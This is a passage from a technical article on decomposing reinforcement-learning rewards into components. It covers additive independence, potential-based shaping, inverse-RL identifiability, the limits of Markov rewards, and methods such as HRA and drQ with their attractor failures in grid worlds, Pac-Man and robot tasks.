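If every combination of feature values occurs, there is at most one way to split the reward into a sum of per-feature components, apart from shifting constants between them. Let $x$ and $y$ be two features, and suppose that $f(x)+g(y)$ and $f'(x)+g'(y)$ both equal the reward for every combination of their values. Then $f(x)-f'(x) = g'(y)-g(y)$. The left side does not change with $y$ and the right side does not change with $x$, so both equal a constant, which is the amount shifted from one component to the other. The argument fails for features that always appear together, because some combinations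 of their values never occur.

### A reward for two things at once

The reward in the key-and-door task cannot be split this way. The agent receives 1 when it holds the key and stands at the door, and the episode then ends. These two features can vary independently. Opening the door would be a less convenient feature because the agent cannot do it without the key, so one combination would never occur.

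| Holds the key | Stands at the door | Reward | Required sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | $f(0)+g(0)$ |
| yes | no | 0 | $f(1)+g(0)$ |
| no | yes | 0 | $f(0)+g(1)$ |
| yes | yes | 1 | $f(1)+g(1)$ |

Adding the top and bottom rows gives $f(0)+f(1)+g(0)+g(1)=1$. Adding the two middle rows gives the same four terms but a total of 0, so no choice of $f$ and $g$ can satisfy both equations.

For any two yes-or-no features, a split exists exactly when the interaction between them is zero:

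$$\Delta = r(1,1)-r(1,0)-r(0,1)+r(0,0) = 0$$

In that case, $f(x)=r(x,0)$ and $g(y)=r(0,y)-r(0,0)$ work. Here $\Delta = 1$, so every sum $f+g$ differs from at least one of the four rewards by at least $\Delta/4 = 0.25$. The sum with the smallest maximum error gives −0.25 for neither feature, 0.25 for either one alone and 0.75 for both. This is a bad reward to train on because an agent that carries the key for four steps collects 1, more than the 0.75 it gets for taking the key to the door.

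The sum works if we add a component for "both" that is nonzero only when the agent holds the key at the door. But the top three rows of the table then force $f(1)=f(0)$ and $g(1)=g(0)$, so the "key" and "door" components are constants. The "both" component provides the whole reward of 1, which makes it identical to the original sparse reward.

### Additive independence

Decision theorists, including Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, studied the same question for utility, a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome. Their condition for writing utility as a sum over features is additive independence. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) defines it using lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Features are additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each individual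 feature the same probabilities. Utility is a sum of one function per feature if and only if this condition holds. A sum implies the condition because its expected value is the sum of its terms' expected values, and each of those depends only on one feature's probabilities.

In an example from Bacchus and Grove, a person has a utility of 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy and 0 when neither. The person's expected utility is 2 if all four outcomes are equally likely, and 2.5 if a coin flip decides between having both and having neither. Each lottery gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, but the person prefers the coin flip, so additive independence fails. It would hold if the utility of having both were 3, because the two lotteries would then each have an expected utility of 1.5.

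A feature can help in every case and still have no fixed value. For example, health might add 2 to a person's reward without wealth and 4 with it. A key that is useful only at a door doesn't even help in every case, because it adds nothing elsewhere. A coin flip between having the key at the door and having neither feature gives an expected reward of 0.5, while a flip between having the key elsewhere and being at the door without it gives 0. Both flips give each feature with probability one half, so their expected rewards would be equal if the reward were a sum of the two features. Lunar Lander's fuel penalty does have a fixed value, since firing an engine subtracts the same amount whether or not the craft later crashes.

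The same test applies to grading reports. If better sources add a different number of points to a report with a good argument than to one with a poor argument, then sources have no score that is independent of the argument.

When features interact, a looser model gives a term to each group of features and lets the groups overlap. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, a 2016 paper on this kind of model, mentions the choice of wine and main course in a restaurant, where the preferred wine can depend on the dish, so the two need a shared term. The price is that the terms lose their separate meaning, as Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, show with three features and two overlapping terms:

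$$u_1(x_1,x_2)+u_2(x_2,x_3) = \big[u_1(x_1,x_2)+h(x_2)\big]+\big[u_2(x_2,x_3)-h(x_2)\big]$$

Suppose $u_1$ is 10 for one value of $x_2$ and 5 for another. If $h$ is −5 for the first value and 5 for the second, adding it changes the term to 5 and 10. The total stays the same, but someone looking only at the first term would now reach the opposite conclusion about which value is better. Fishburn addresses this by choosing a default outcome and defining every term by comparison with it. This makes the terms unique for a given default and order of terms, but the choice of default is a convention, and a different one can give different terms.

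### Intermediate rewards that cancel out

A reward given only when both features are present cannot be split into a separate reward for each. An intermediate reward partway through the task can still cut the search from a million episodes to a few thousand. It does not have to be part of the original reward, since it can be added temporarily and subtracted later.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra payments are safe. They are the potential-based shaping rewards described earlier, $F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where the function $\Phi$ is called the potential. Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_{T+1}$ after the action at step $T$, the added rewards telescope, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

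$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the episode is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions cannot change where it started, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank. By the same argument, shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in any later state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$.

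For the ten-step episode with $\gamma=0.9$, let the potential be 0.4 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the episode ends.

| Action | Original reward | Shaping reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: walk to the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: pick up the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 6–9: carry the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04 each | −0.04 each |
| 10: open the door | 1 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0.6 |

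The agent now gets a reward for picking up the key, five steps before the door opens. Discounted to the start of the episode, the shaping rewards are 0.236 for the pickup, −0.081 for the carrying and −0.155 at the door, which add up to zero. An agent that never reaches the door loses the 0.4 when time runs out. Picking up the key and dropping it again also gains nothing. The potential has to be zero after the episode ends because, if it stayed at 0.4, an agent could gain shaping reward by finishing with the key in hand.

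Ng and colleagues also prove that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by proving that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition even if the guarantee only has to hold in a much smaller set of environments.

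How much shaping helps depends on the potential. In a predictable environment, the ideal potential for each state is the best return obtainable from it, but a designer who knew that potential would already have solved the task. With it, the reward plus shaping is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning's updates as adding the potential $\Phi(s)$ to the starting Q-values. Q-learning moves each Q-value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose two Q-learners have the same experiences, but one receives shaping rewards and the other starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-values. The potential changes an update by the same amount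 whether it enters through the reward or through the Q-values, so the two learners make identical corrections throughout training. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, as almost all common rules do.

Shaping is thus equivalent to a first guess about which states are promising, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose starting values are too low may take exponential time to find a goal, while one whose starting values are too high can find it in polynomial time in predictable environments. Because of this equivalence, a column of rewards labelled "key" may record only the designer's guess about what would help, in a task where the key has no value of its own.

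### What behaviour reveals about a reward

An observer who sees only the agent's behavior cannot tell these cases apart. The original reward and the reward in the last column of the table rank all policies identically, even though only one of them includes a bonus for the key.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, establish exactly how much is recoverable. They assume an agent that maximizes its return plus a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping its choices varied. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and takes better actions more often, so its behaviour contains more information than that of an agent that always picks the best one. Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly, as well as the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$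 that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. For any function $v$ of the state, there is exactly one reward that explains the policy and makes $v$ the agent's expected return, including the bonus:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The last two terms are the average shaping reward for the potential $\Phi=-v$. Every reward that explains the behaviour therefore consists of a part that the behaviour determines and a shaping term that it does not constrain. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy has only 300 independent probabilities, because those in each state must add up to 1, so 100 degrees of freedom remain.

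Setting $v=0$ gives a reward of $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which rewards the agent for each action itself, regardless of what follows. If an agent fetches a key to open a door, this reward explains every move equally well without referring to the key or the door. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make this assumption.

Watching the agent under a second discount factor can resolve the ambiguity, because shaping designed for one discount factor does not cancel under another. Suppose the door is jammed, and an agent with $\gamma=0.5$ receives the rewards in the last column of the table. It gets 0.36 for picking up the key, loses 0.04 on each of four steps while carrying it, and loses 0.4 when time runs out on the next step. The discounted total is 0.31, so the agent fetches the useless key, which it would have no reason to do under the original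 reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant.

The result about different environments is compatible with Ng and colleagues' finding that shaping is harmless in every environment, because Cao and colleagues assume a fixed reward for each state and action. If the same action leads to a different state in the new environment, a shaping reward that used to match the change in potential no longer does. If the designer instead computes the shaping reward from the state the agent actually reaches, it still cancels, and changing the environment alone reveals nothing about it.

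Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement into a rank test on a matrix that an observer can compute from the discount factors and transition probabilities. They also find that if part of the state evolves on its own, as the weather does, no number of agents is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. An agent might prefer sunshine, but it can't affect the weather, so the preference never shows in its actions.

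Naming the features in advance makes the reward easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues restrict the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, so the observer has to find only the weights. Two sets of weights can produce the same policy in one environment only if their rewards differ by a shaping term, and a short list of features can express few such terms. This approach assumes that the list is complete. If it leaves out something the agent cares about, the observer may attribute the reward to the wrong features.

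### Goals that no sum of rewards can express

The rewards considered so far are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express some goals, so for those goals there is no such reward to split into features. In one example, the agent has two actions in each of two states, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses different actions in the two states.

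A simplified version, in which the agent visits one state and then the other whatever it does, shows why. The return from choosing action $a$ and then action $b$ is $r_1(a)+\gamma r_2(b)$. Writing $V_{ab}$ for this return,

$$V_{12}+V_{21}=V_{11}+V_{22}$$

The two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The same arithmetic applied to the key and the door, with two features instead of two moments in time. The instruction "always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two.

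Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and almost every setting they tried had at least one set that no Markov reward could express. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them by a single action, and solves a set of linear inequalities.

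Abel and Dabney are also among the authors of a reply. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which preferences a Markov reward can express, starting from preferences between probability distributions over histories, the sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

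- **Completeness:** of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same third option does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount between 0 and 1.

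The two-state goal violates the last axiom, which allows a common first step to weaken a preference but not to reverse it. Under this goal, the agent should prefer action 2 after taking action 1, and action 1 after taking action 2. Bowling and colleagues add that including more in the state resolves the example. If the state records the agent's earlier action, a reward function can assign a higher value to choosing the other one. Their reply therefore specifies when the counterexamples arise and how to avoid them, but the goal still cannot be expressed in the original states.

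If each component is Markov and all share one discount factor, their sum is itself a Markov reward. A sum of named components therefore cannot express any goal that a single Markov reward cannot.

The situation changes when components have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives the following totals.

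| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves a limit on combining objectives that each satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and are consistent over time. If their discount factors can differ, no combined preference can satisfy the same axioms, give every objective some influence, and be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. A Markov combination is possible when the discount factors are equal.

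Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. Each objective's weight shrinks by its own discount factor at every step, so the agent must store one extra number per objective. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. A designer who gives "fuel" and "safe landing" different discount factors and simply adds their Q-values may get an agent that, like the procrastinator, fails to follow its own plan.

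Even with equal discounts, adding is only one way to combine components. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$. They prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum does:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

This excludes many rules people would naturally choose. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can rank policies by their worst component, by how many components reach a threshold, or by one component, using another only to break ties. A Markov reward also can't express the goal of maximizing one component while keeping another above a minimum.

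Suppose one policy writes reports that score 1 for sources and 0 for argument, another does the reverse, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If each policy is judged by its weaker score, the third is best. But a weighted sum with any positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives the third policy $0.4(w_1+w_2)$, which is less than the larger weight, so at least one of the other two policies scores higher.

These results concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But training on a hard task seldom reaches the optimum, so the policy the designer gets depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies. To judge reports by the weaker of their scores for sources and argument, the designer has to keep the two scores separate and use a learning algorithm that applies this rule.

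## Learning a separate value for each reward component

An agent that keeps the components of its reward separate must still choose one action at each step. In Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition, each component has a sub-agent that reports its Q-value for every available action to a central arbitrator, which selects the action whose Q-values have the largest sum.

Sub-agents give the arbitrator more information when they report a value for each action than when they only recommend one. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a simulated rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf. Suppose the food component has values of 1.0 for going north, 0.8 for east and 0 for south, while the wolf component has 0, 0.8 and 1.0. If each sub-agent reported only its best action, the arbitrator would have to choose between north and south. Adding the values gives 1.0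 for north, 1.6 for east and 1.0 for south, so the rabbit goes east.

Separate values can also be easier to learn, because each may depend on only part of the state. On a 5 × 5 grid, the rabbit, the wolf and the food can each be in 25 places, which makes 15,625 states. The food component needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and the wolf component needs only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each has 625 states. But the rabbit's later moves depend on both the wolf and the food, so a sub-agent that tracks only one of them has to make an assumption about those moves to value the current one.

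### Three assumptions about the next action

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the component rewards $r_c$ and arrives in state $s'$. Each component Q-value then moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

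Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods that differ only in the next action $a'$.

| Method | Next action $a'$ in the target for component $c$ |
|---|---|
| HRA | the best action for that component, $\arg\max_{a} Q_c(s',a)$ |
| SARSA | the action the agent actually takes next |
| drQ | the best action for the sum, $\arg\max_{a}\sum_{k} Q_k(s',a)$ |

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the sequence it learns from. drQ stands for decomposed reward Q-learning, which Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted from a method for teams of agents.

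The room with a red door and a blue door, where the agent can open only one, shows the difference. When the agent has just entered, opening the red door gives the red component a value of 1 and the blue component a value of 0, and opening the blue door gives the reverse. HRA uses 1 for both components, a total of 2 that no agent can collect. drQ chooses one door for both components, so it uses 1 for that door's component and 0 for the other. If the agent opens a door next, SARSA also uses 1 for the component of the door it opens and 0 for the other.

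### When waiting looks better than acting

HRA's overestimate follows from a general inequality. No component is worth more under a shared action than under its own best action, so

$$\max_{a}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a)\;\le\;\sum_{c}\max_{a}Q_c(s',a)$$

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every component. Ordinary Q-learning uses the left side and HRA uses the right, so HRA overestimates the value of states where the components favour different actions. Russell and Zimdars called this the "illusion of control". *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects that term with a failure other researchers found later.

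*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that the overestimate can stop an agent from ever reaching a goal. In a version of the two-door room, the agent has a third action, waiting, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Action | Red component | Blue component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the red door | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open the blue door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

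Each component's value for waiting is computed as if the agent will open that component's door one step later. The agent therefore waits, and because the values are the same at the next step, it waits forever and gets a return of 0. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Breaking ties at random does not help, because waiting has a strictly higher combined value than any other action. An agent can also get stuck while moving, if it wanders among several such states.

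If the rewards behind the doors are $r_1$ and $r_2$, waiting is better when $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$ exceeds the larger reward. This requires $\gamma$ to be above 0.5 when the rewards are equal and above 0.75 when one is three times the other.

An attractor can arise even when the agent has no explicit option to wait. In another of Laroche and colleagues' examples, the agent stands against a wall to its south, with one fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Every fruit is worth 1. Stepping towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so the summed value of that step is $\gamma+2\gamma^3$. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits two moves away, for a summed value of $3\gamma^2$.

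| Discount factor | Step towards a fruit | Walk into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 2.43 |

Moving into the wall has the higher estimate whenever $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best possible route collects the fruits on the second, sixth and tenth moves for a return of 1.88, well below both estimates in the bottom row.

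Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur if no action is worse for any component than wasting a turn, that is, if $Q_c(s,a)\ge\gamma\max_{a'}Q_c(s,a')$ for every component, state and action. Scheduling can meet this condition when each component tracks the progress of one job, since work on one job only delays the others. The two-door room violates it because opening the red door reduces the blue component's value to 0, below the 0.9 for waiting. Navigation usually violates it too, because a step in the wrong direction takes a second step to undo.

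A low discount factor can also rule out attractors. A value of $\gamma\le 1/(|A|-1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, is low enough if moves have predictable effects, the agent can undo any move with one further move, and no reward is negative. For an agent that moves in four directions, the limit is 1/3. At that discount, a fruit ten moves away is worth about 0.00005, so the agent can hardly distinguish it from no fruit. Both conditions ensure that the agent keeps making progress towards some goal, but not that it follows the best policy.

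### One policy for all the components

SARSA and drQ have no attractors of this kind because every component uses the same next action. Let $a^+$ be the best action for the sum in state $s'$. Adding up drQ's targets gives

$$\sum_{c}\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+)\big]=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a')$$

The right side is the target of ordinary Q-learning for the undivided reward. If the agent stores its values in a table with one entry for each state and action, and both methods start from the same totals and use the same experience, drQ's total matches ordinary Q-learning's value after every update. In this setting, dividing the reward doesn't change how fast the agent learns, and its only benefit is the breakdown of the total. Faster learning requires another change, such as learning each component's value from only part of the state.

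Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that under drQ each component Q-value converges, with probability 1, to its correct value under the optimal policy. The theorem needs the usual conditions for Q-learning: the agent must update every state–action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy

$$\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty$$

The total value converges by the standard theory. Proving that the components also converge requires a further argument, because their targets depend on the best action for the sum, which keeps changing early in training. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that after a finite number of updates, the learning rule settles into a form whose only stable solution is the correct set of component values.

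The theorem refers to "the" optimal policy, but there can be several, and the component values can depend on which one the agent follows. In the two-door room, opening either door is optimal and gives a total value of 1. The red and blue components are 1 and 0 if the agent chooses the red door, and 0 and 1 if it chooses the blue door.

SARSA converges to the component values of the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploration. For example, an agent that moves at random 10% of the time beside a cliff has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. If the reward for falling is −10, the cliff component includes an expected loss of 0.25 for that step, even if the agent stops exploring after training and never falls. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that exploring less does not solve the problem, because the agent needs to try inferior actions to learn accurate values for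 them.

Both methods are harder to justify when each component receives only part of the state. A component that receives only the food's location cannot determine which action maximizes the sum of the components' values. Laroche and colleagues prove that drQ's rule, which they call "empathic" planning, leads to the optimal policy if every component receives the full state. When components receive only part of it, each has to estimate the shared action, and the guarantee no longer holds.

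A simpler option, "agnostic" planning, assumes that all later actions are random. The target for each component is then

$$r_c+\frac{\gamma}{|A|}\sum_{a'}Q_c(s',a')$$

The sum of the components' averages equals the average of their sum, which is not generally true of maxima. This rule therefore creates no attractors, and each component's values can be learned without information about which actions the other components favor. The agent still takes the action with the highest summed value at each step. But the values assume that it will move randomly afterward, so crossing a narrow bridge looks dangerous even if the agent could do it safely.

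### Collecting fruit with ten outputs

Van Seijen and colleagues first tested HRA on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. At the start of each episode, five of the locations held a fruit. The agent started in a random place and received a reward of 1 for each fruit it ate. The episode ended when it had eaten all five or after 300 steps.

Van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with DQN, a standard method that trains a neural network to predict Q-values for the undivided reward. Both methods used the same network, with 110 inputs for the agent's position and the fruits, a layer of 250 units, and ten heads, each with one output for each of the four actions. A final layer with fixed weights added the heads together. DQN trained the network to make the sum accurate, while HRA trained each head to predict the reward from one location. They found that HRA clearly outperformed DQN.

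Van Seijen and colleagues trained both HRA and DQN with two targets, the usual maximum over actions and the average over random actions. DQN did best with the maximum, while HRA did best with the average, which avoids the separate maxima that create attractors. With the random-action target, the component values sum to the value of the undivided reward, so both methods were learning the same total with the same network. HRA still beat DQN in this comparison, which is good evidence that the separate training signals helped.

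Adding knowledge of the task improved HRA further. Restricting each head's input to the agent's position and the fruit at the head's own location helped HRA, but DQN got worse with the same restricted network. The full task has up to 63,800 combinations of position and remaining fruits, while a head whose fruit is still there has only 100 possible positions. Giving HRA the list of states that could yield no further reward produced another large gain. Each head's problem was then so small that the researchers replaced the hidden layer with a table.

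Laroche and colleagues examined why an incorrect target might still be useful. They placed five fruits on a 5 × 5 grid and trained networks to reproduce known values for 1,000 states, so exploration did not affect the results. With perfect values, an agent that used the optimal return for the whole task did much better than one that used the sum of separate maxima. After training on the limited data, the second agent did better because the sum of separate maxima was easier to learn. Learning the components individually was faster still. The advantage tended to disappear as $\gamma$ approached 1 and attractors became more common.

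### Ghosts and a standstill

Laroche and colleagues observed an attractor in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The maze has 75 possible fruit locations and two ghosts that move at random. Each fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives a reward of −10. The game has about $10^{28}$ states, but the input to each fruit component is only the agent's position and whether that component's fruit remains.

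| Next action assumed | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each component | 0.9 | Stands in the centre until a ghost approaches |
| Best for each component | 0.4 | Nearly optimal |
| Random | 0.9 | Avoids ghosts too widely and rarely eats every fruit |
| Best for the sum, estimated | 0.9 | Nearly optimal |

The low discount factor worked because going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. Adding random noise to the rewards made it less effective. At $\gamma=0.4$, a fruit ten moves away is worth 0.0003, which even slight noise conceals, while at 0.9 it is worth 0.39. The agent that assumed the best action for the sum outperformed the short-sighted one even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance. It learned reliably in these experiments, although it isn't guaranteed to with partial views.

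### Ms. Pac-Man with and without a memory

HRA's best-known result is on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward component. The table shows the average human score and the scores of several methods from a fixed start, which is always the same, and a random start, which is a point taken from a human player's game.

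| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

A3C, a standard method that learns from the undivided score, trained on 800 million frames of the game, compared with about 150 million for HRA. Giving A3C the object positions, which HRA also had, made little difference to its score, so object positions alone don't explain HRA's result.

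HRA also had a lot of other help, however. It learned how easily Ms. Pac-Man could reach each location on a map, assuming random moves, rather than learning a value for each pellet from the points it scored. It built close to 1,800 of these location functions, each covering about 1,000 states, compared with about $10^{77}$ for the whole game. When an object was at a location, the program multiplied that location's function by a weight for the object.

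The appendix to *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* lists weights of 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one. These weights differ somewhat from the game's points, so the components added up to a version of the score that the designers had adjusted. In the game itself, a fruit earns between 100 and 5,000 points, and touching a dangerous ghost takes away a life but no points.

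The researchers also had to correct how the agent summed the component values. With no exploration mechanism, the agent repeated the same bad route. Adding random values to the sum for the first 50 steps fixed this, and the score rose to about 10,000 before falling again. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values dominated the sum and the agent could not finish the level. The researchers rescaled the positive components to lie between 0 and 1, reduced the ghost weight to −10, and added a bonus for rarely tried actions.

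Van Seijen and colleagues also report a score of 999,990, the highest the game can display, after fewer than 3,000 episodes. The highest human score they cite is 266,330. Their result depended on an extra head that recorded every sequence of actions that had completed a level without losing a life. When a level came up again, the head gave the recorded actions such high values that the agent repeated them. This works because the game always starts the same way and its apparent randomness repeats. The researchers state that this memory does not generalise, so the result for the decomposition itself is 25,304 points, or 23,770 from random starts.

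### CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA's original rule, which takes a separate maximum for each component, in a small grid called CliffWorld. The reward has four components: −10 for cliffs, −20 for a monster, +10 for gold, and +1 and +15 for two treasures. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best policy goes around and along the cliffs to the larger treasure.

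HRA, SARSA and drQ all used the same kind of simple network, with one linear function per component and a discount factor of 0.99. The results are averages over five runs, with ten test games at each stage of training. SARSA and drQ learned the optimal policy, but HRA did not. The true component values can be calculated for this small grid. The values that SARSA and drQ learned ended up almost equal to the true ones for their policies, while HRA's remained far off.

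HRA's agent reached the square directly below the treasure, then walked into the wall beside it until time ran out. This is the same kind of attractor as in the two-door room. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the gold component for that action is zero. Walking into the wall lowers the treasure component only from 15 to 14.85 and keeps the gold component, which is calculated as if the agent will go to the gold next. Any gold value above 0.15 therefore keeps the agent at the wall.

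Results were similar in Lunar Lander. SARSA and drQ learned to land consistently, but HRA's policy became steadily worse, and its craft tipped over or flew out of the frame.

HRA could do well in fruit collection and badly in CliffWorld because the goals conflict in different ways. Eating one fruit leaves the others available and adds only some extra distance, whereas collecting the treasure in CliffWorld removes every other reward at once. The targets also differed. HRA's best results in fruit collection and Ms. Pac-Man came from values that assumed random moves, not from maximizing each component's value separately.

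### Several values in robot control

A robot arm can move by any amount, so an algorithm cannot list all its actions and compare their total Q-values. Actor-critic methods instead train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their Q-values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives the critic one output per reward component and trains the actor on the sum of these outputs. Each output estimates a component's value under the actor's current policy, so the sum estimates that policy's Q-value for the full reward.

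Their first version performed worse than the original algorithm, soft actor-critic. That algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because training tends to favour actions whose values are too high by chance. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately is too pessimistic. Suppose one critic gives two components values of 3 and 1, and the other gives 1 and 3. Both totals are 4, but the separate minima add up to only 2. This error is the opposite of HRA's, since a sum of minima is never more than the minimum of the sums. The researchers corrected it by taking all the component values from the critic with the lower total.

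Learning several outputs at once can also pull the shared network in conflicting directions. MacGlashan and colleagues addressed this with a method that chooses each update to help the component that would improve least. With both corrections, the decomposed algorithm did slightly better than the original across eight simulated control tasks, and much better on one, a two-legged robot walking over obstacles. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the version without the second correction did worse than all the others.

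Separate outputs also let the designer change a component's weight during training without the agent having to relearn that component's value for the current policy. Early in training, the two-legged robot tended to stand still because the penalty for falling outweighed the reward for moving forward. It made more forward progress in this period when MacGlashan and colleagues raised the penalty's weight gradually from 0.01 to 1. They point out that the component values for the current policy do not show how an agent would behave if it retrained fully under new weights.

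Researchers have since used separate values on physical robots. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, trained a two-armed wheeled robot on four tasks, including wiping a whiteboard and sweeping rubbish into a bag. The robot first learned a set of abstract actions in a rough simulation, each meant to control one thing, such as the position of its base. On the real tasks, each reward component had its own Q-function, which left out the abstract actions that did not affect that component. After 50 minutes of practice per task, the robot succeeded in 9, 8, 9 and 7 out of 10 trials on the four tasks. No competing method succeeded in more than 4 out of 10.

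Those competing methods lacked the abstract actions, so the gap does not measure the benefit of separate Q-functions. Hu and colleagues tested that benefit more directly in the simulation stage by replacing the separate functions with a single Q-network. The separate functions produced abstract actions with more distinct effects than the single network did, averaged over three runs.

*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) takes a similar approach with two components, one for the task and one for grasping. It argues that decomposition helps most when the difficulty is estimating values rather than learning a useful description of what the robot observes. It also states that each component should depend on a small set of state variables, with little overlap between components.

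### Components on different scales

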